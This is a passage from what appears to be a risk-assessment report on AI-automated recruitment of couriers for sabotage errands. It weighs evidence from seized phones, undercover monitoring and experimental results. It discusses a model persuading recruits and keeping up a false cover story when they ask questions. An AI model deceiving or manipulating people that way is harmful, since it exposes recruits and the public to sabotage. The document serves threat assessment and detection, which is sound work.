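None of these facts proves that a model wrote the messages. Saved replies can make a human recruiter look automated, and a recruiter who drafts every message with AI can show no sign of it. Evidence from the recruiter's side, such as account data, payments to an AI company or a seized computer, would be far stronger. The facts from phones are more useful for following trends. If recruiters began holding long, personal conversations with hundreds of people at once, in languages they had previously handled badly, investigators would have good reason to check whether they were using a model.

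Seized phones mostly belong to people who agreed to work for a recruiter. Police could learn about the others by having undercover accounts answer a fixed number of recruitment advertisements every month and record what happens, including when the recruiter never replies. Repeating this for years would show whether recruiters were becoming faster or more patient. Police forces could pool the totals without sharing names or chats, which would protect recruits who have not yet stood trial and people who refused.

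### Results that would change the level of concern

The most worrying experimental result would be for a model to get as many people through the whole chain of errands as experienced human recruiters did, at a much lower cost and with almost no help from staff. It would be even more worrying if the model were open-weight. A large advantage over the scripted bot would also matter, particularly among volunteers who had asked what the errand was for, because it would suggest that AI can keep a false story going when a courier asks questions.

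We should be less concerned if a scripted bot does about as well as the AI model when both offer recruits the same fee, because recruiters already have such bots. We should also be less concerned if the model is better at friendly conversation but doesn't get more errands finished, or if it regularly pays people who send fake proof that they did the errand. A finding that AI doesn't help experienced recruiters would be less reassuring if it helps beginners a lot, because small groups could then recruit too.

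High scores for trust or persuasion are only weak evidence that AI adds to recruitment unless people also act differently. A fully trained model's refusal is reassuring about that model, but it is weak evidence about what a recruiter could do with another one. Google applies similar reasoning to its own releases, and considers the added risk low if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. By that standard, releasing another capable model might add little risk even if the overall danger from automated recruitment were high.

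Evidence from real cases should count for more than any of these experiments. If seized records showed one operator using a model to run hundreds of recruits who completed their tasks, it would hardly matter whether carrying empty boxes in an experiment was realistic. If recruiters adopted AI widely but attacks did not become more frequent or more serious, something other than conversation would probably be limiting sabotage.
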